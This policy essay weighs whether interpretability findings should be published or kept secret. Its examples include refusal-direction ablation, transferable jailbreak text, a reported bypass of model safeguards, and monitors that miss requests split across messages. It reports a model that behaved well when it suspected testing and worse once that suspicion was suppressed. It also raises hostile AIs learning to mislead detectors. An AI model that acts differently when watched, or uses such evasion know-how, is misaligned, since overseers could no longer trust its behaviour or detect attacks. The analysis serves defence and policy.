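Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, argue that whoever best understands AI systems will lead the industry. They compare interpretability to biochemistry: drug companies, they say, succeed by understanding genes and chemistry rather than by guessing at new medicines. In their view, US companies hold the country back by closing their models to outside researchers. In March 2025, work on the internals of reasoning models centred on China's DeepSeek R1 because OpenAI gave researchers no access to the internals of its own. OpenAI has since released open models such as gpt-oss-120b, but its strongest models are still closed.

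Bau and colleagues want the US government to fund the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a system that lets researchers run their own code inside a model's computations on the provider's machines. They can study the computations but can't copy the weights. The provider can monitor their work and limit how much data they download.

If closed-model companies adopted this system, they would lose part of the protection that the access requirement now gives them. Casper and colleagues would call this de facto white-box access. A rival posing as a researcher could find the refusal direction in the closed model and search for text that suppresses it, without stealing anything. The rival still couldn't steer other customers' sessions if the company kept them separate. Bau and colleagues' security argument is mainly about copying, so a company would need further safeguards, such as verifying researchers'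 identities.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, published a memo with similar aims, *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*. It recommends that the government fund interpretability, work with companies to find and repair weaknesses in high-stakes systems, and prefer more interpretable systems when it buys AI. It also suggests that studying how models process harmful prompts could lead to better defences against jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues built their attack on the same kind of study, so suppressing this research would hold back both attacks and defences.

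Directional ablation already works, but some of the defensive benefits of interpretability are still to come. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes that developers who can see inside their models might one day block all jailbreaks systematically, whereas today they can only find them by trial. He expects interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose problems within 5 to 10 years.

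Some defensive uses of interventions on a model's internals already exist, though. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some safety tests, the model showed signs of suspecting it was being tested more than 80 per cent of the time, which made its good behaviour hard to trust. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often, which gave a more accurate test result.

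CNAS argues that many of the same tools help against tampering and misalignment, in which a model pursues objectives its developers didn't intend. A tampered model may behave much like a misaligned one, so an agency checking for sabotage would benefit from developers' safety research. CNAS thinks competition leaves companies with too little reason to invest in this work, and recommends federal funding.

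The access requirement favours the defender. A company has its own model's weights and controls the running copy, so it can apply a newly published method immediately, while its rival has to use a surrogate model. But the defender has to stop nearly every attack, because a single success may be enough for the attacker.

### The "defender's advantage"

Marius makes a related argument, borrowed from biosecurity, in a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Better ventilation protects people from many diseases without teaching anyone to make a more dangerous virus, whereas research into what viruses can do helps attackers more. Marius argues that many interpretability tools resemble ventilation because they do more to make AI safe than to make it more capable. He thinks this is clearest for general methods, and that thoroughly understanding one specific phenomenon might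 help safety barely more than capabilities.

Marius's example of a risky result is the researcher Neel Nanda's analysis of "grokking", in which a model suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. Someone might use the analysis to speed up training, though Marius thinks Nanda was right to publish it. Nanda replied that the work concerned toy models far from the frontier. He thought any effect on capabilities would be too indirect to predict, and that the benefits outweighed it.

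This exchange compares gains in safety with gains in capability, so it doesn't settle the question of counter-AI. A finding can help an attacker without making any model more capable. Huang and colleagues' attack texts, for example, got past GPT-4o's safeguards.

Marius's distinction between general methods and specific findings is more useful here. A general method for finding activation directions helps anyone who has a model, including its owner, while text that defeats a specific service mainly helps attackers until the company fixes the weakness.

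A commenter on the post wanted much more secrecy, arguing that once researchers publish an interpretability tool, a future hostile AI trained on the whole internet would know what the tool looks for and how to mislead it. The commenter proposed sharing such research through an encrypted or offline library. Another commenter noted that Marius was worried about research that speeds up AI development, while the first commenter was worried about an AI that exploits the tools meant to check it.

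The critic's scenario is speculative, but a human adversary could also learn from a published description of a detector. Marius himself accepts that researchers could share some results only with a select group.

### Which findings companies could keep secret

RAND's 2026 study of research secrecy covers "algorithmic insights", meaning new techniques that make AI systems more efficient, more capable or easier to deploy. It excludes model weights and general knowledge that is already public, so most published interpretability work falls outside its scope. An unpublished monitor that made a model safe enough to deploy might fall within it. RAND takes no position on which insights companies should protect.

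The study lists properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect:

- how large and complex it is
- how many people need to know it
- where it is stored
- whether outsiders can infer it from the system's behaviour.

Its value to a thief also depends on how well it transfers to other models and how long it remains useful before someone else discovers it.

By these measures, directional ablation would have been a poor candidate for secrecy, because its formula fits on one line, it works on many model families, and anyone with an open model can test it. A detector inside a closed model is a better candidate, because few employees need to know its details and outsiders see only some of its effects.

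Secrecy is also burdensome. RAND defines five levels of protection for insights, and the top two may require limits on researchers' travel and communication. The experts it consulted considered careless conversation and other human weaknesses a serious risk at every level. A company might accept such restrictions for a few projects, but they would be very hard to impose on a field that includes many universities.

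### How US export rules treat models and research

US export regulations generally don't cover information freely available to the public, so they don't restrict published interpretability papers. The government's attempts to control AI have instead focused on chips, weights and, more recently, access to models.

In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced an export control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that exporters would need a licence for a closed model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. BIS believed no existing model met the criteria. The control excluded published weights and didn't necessarily cover a model's architecture or related code.

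It also excluded any closed model trained with less computing power than the most powerful published one. If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would have been exempt. This fits the argument about access, since restricting a closed model achieves less when anyone can download a stronger one. But the exemption is based only on the capability that the weights provide. For counter-AI, a weaker model could still be worth stealing if a rival's government relied on it.

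BIS announced that it would not enforce that control, then formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule that rescinded it restricts advanced chips and remote access to computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that this rule took effect on 19 November.

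The government has also restricted individual models by letter. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the order reportedly followed a warning from a US company that researchers had found a way past the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

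Fable returned on 1 July with more safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved US institutions, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules.

Neither account links the bypass to interpretability research. The episode still shows how the government might respond to a dangerous finding. Officials restricted access to the models, not publication of the finding, and they used powers that don't depend on how the researchers made the finding. Mondaq notes that treating access to a model as an export was a new use of those powers.

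### What different publications give an outsider

"Interpretability research" covers publications that differ greatly in how much they help someone with no access to a rival's model.

| Publication | What an outsider gains | What it takes to use it against a rival |
|---|---|---|
| A general method, such as how to find a refusal direction | A way to study any model the outsider holds | Access to the rival's model, or further work on a surrogate |
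| The refusal direction of a named open model | A saving of about an hour's work | Write access to a running copy of that model |
| Tested attack text that transfers to closed models | A working attack, until the company fixes the weakness | An account, or another way to get text into the system |
| A developer's findings about its own closed model or detectors | Information that is hard to get from outside | Sometimes only an account |

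The access requirement is a good argument for publishing general methods and directions for open models, but not for publishing tested attack text. Researchers needed white-box access to a surrogate model to build that text, but a reader only has to send it. An exemption for research that "requires white-box access" would therefore mistakenly cover Huang and colleagues' attack texts. A better rule would be based on what access someone needs to use the published result.

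A developer's findings about its own closed model need more care, because they vary widely in how much they help outsiders. Amodei describes how Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and released a version of one of its models that was obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge. Knowing that a bridge feature exists doesn't help an outsider, who can't turn it up or down. But if a paper reported that a company's monitor misses requests split across several messages, anyone with an account could try that at once, without knowing anything else about the model.

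Such a detail could also make an attack harder to notice. Suppose one attack text in 20 gets past a monitor. An attacker who knows nothing about the monitor needs 20 attempts on average, and the company may notice the 19 that fail. An attacker who knows what the monitor misses might need only two or three. If the company uses the same monitor to detect tampering and misalignment, as CNAS's argument suggests it might, publishing the flaw could make both harder to detect.

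Amodei recommends that developers treat interpretability checks on their most important models like a hidden test, because a model trained to pass a check may learn to do so without becoming safer. He is writing about the developer's own training, but an attacker who could run a published detector could similarly optimise text against it.

If a company kept everything about its detectors secret, outside researchers would find fewer faults, and customers would have to take the company's word for how well the detectors work. CNAS warns the US government against relying solely on developers' claims. A company could instead publish how often a detector fails and give the details only to trusted evaluators.

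### Comparing the remedies

The value of secrecy depends partly on how soon an adversary would find the same thing without help. Suppose researchers privately tell a company about a weakness, and the company starts work on a repair straight away. The time during which an adversary knows about the weakness but the company hasn't fixed it is:

exposure = repair time − min(publication delay, time to rediscovery)

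If the result is negative, the exposure is zero. Suppose the repair takes three months and an adversary would find the weakness alone in eight. Publishing immediately gives three months of exposure, while a three-month delay gives none, so withholding the paper forever would gain nothing more. If the adversary would find the weakness in one month, the exposure is two months whether the paper is delayed three months or withheld forever. In practice, nobody knows in advance how long rediscovery will take.

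Withholding papers on general methods would achieve little. The refusal-direction method has been public since 2024. Without it, an adversary could still remove an open model's refusals by fine-tuning, or jailbreak a weakly guarded closed model with public techniques for as little as $58. A capable team with an open model could probably also rediscover the method.

Withholding papers would also slow defenders. Brugere and colleagues designed their defence in response to published attacks, and Kuo and colleagues used ablation to expose flaws in earlier defences. Withholding papers could also disrupt international research. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American AI safety researchers have co-written papers with Chinese researchers more often than with those of any other country since 2017, although most American work in the field has no foreign co-authors.

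Delaying publication makes sense for working attack text and for flaws in a company's detectors, if the company can repair them. Fable returned 19 days after the Commerce Department's order, but that period also included dealings with the government, so it only roughly indicates how long repairs take. An adversary could find such weaknesses unaided by testing the service. Gleave estimates that doing so takes weeks for the best-guarded models, which suggests that a delay of many months would often add little.

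Delay is less useful for open models. The developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, so the repair time in the formula has no limit. A short delay could still give organisations that run the model time to add filters or switch to another model.

**Securing weights.** An adversary can't rediscover a particular set of weights through its own research, because training a model with the same methods would produce different weights. Protecting weights therefore denies the attacker an exact copy to practise on, which keeping papers secret cannot do. RAND accordingly treats protecting insights as an addition to weight security, not a substitute.

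Bucknall and colleagues suggest that even rival countries could develop common standards for securing weights, as they have for cryptography, while keeping their own arrangements secret. Both sides would benefit if they feared theft by criminals or third countries, though a state that hoped to steal its rival's weights would have less reason to help. Securing weights also would not stop jailbreaks through an ordinary account or attacks using text planted in a document.

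Users can strip the guardrails from an open-weight model, as Amodei notes, so a review before release should measure what the model can do without its refusals. For counter-AI, the review should also identify which of the country's own institutions are likely to build on the model, since attackers will be able to practise on it.

If a review stops a release, an adversary may soon be able to download a model of similar ability, though it can't recreate those exact weights. National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models accounted for about 61 per cent of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. Alibaba's Qwen was the basis for about 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face. If only the United States reviewed releases, attackers would still have plenty of open models to study, and more Western organisations might build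 on Chinese models.
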